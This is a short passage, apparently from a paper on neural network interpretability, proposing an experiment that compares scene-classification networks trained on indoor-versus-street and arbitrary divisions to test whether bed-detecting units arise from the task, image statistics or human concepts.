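A similar experiment with scene photographs could distinguish all three accounts. Suppose one network learns to tell indoor scenes from streets, while another learns an arbitrary division that groups bedrooms with streets and kitchens with offices. In the four-scene example, detecting beds provides 0.11 bits about the first division and 0.27 bits about the second. The task account therefore predicts more bed units in the second network. The image-statistics account predicts similar numbers in both. The human-labels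 account predicts fewer in the second, because people have a concept of "indoors" but none of "bedroom or street".
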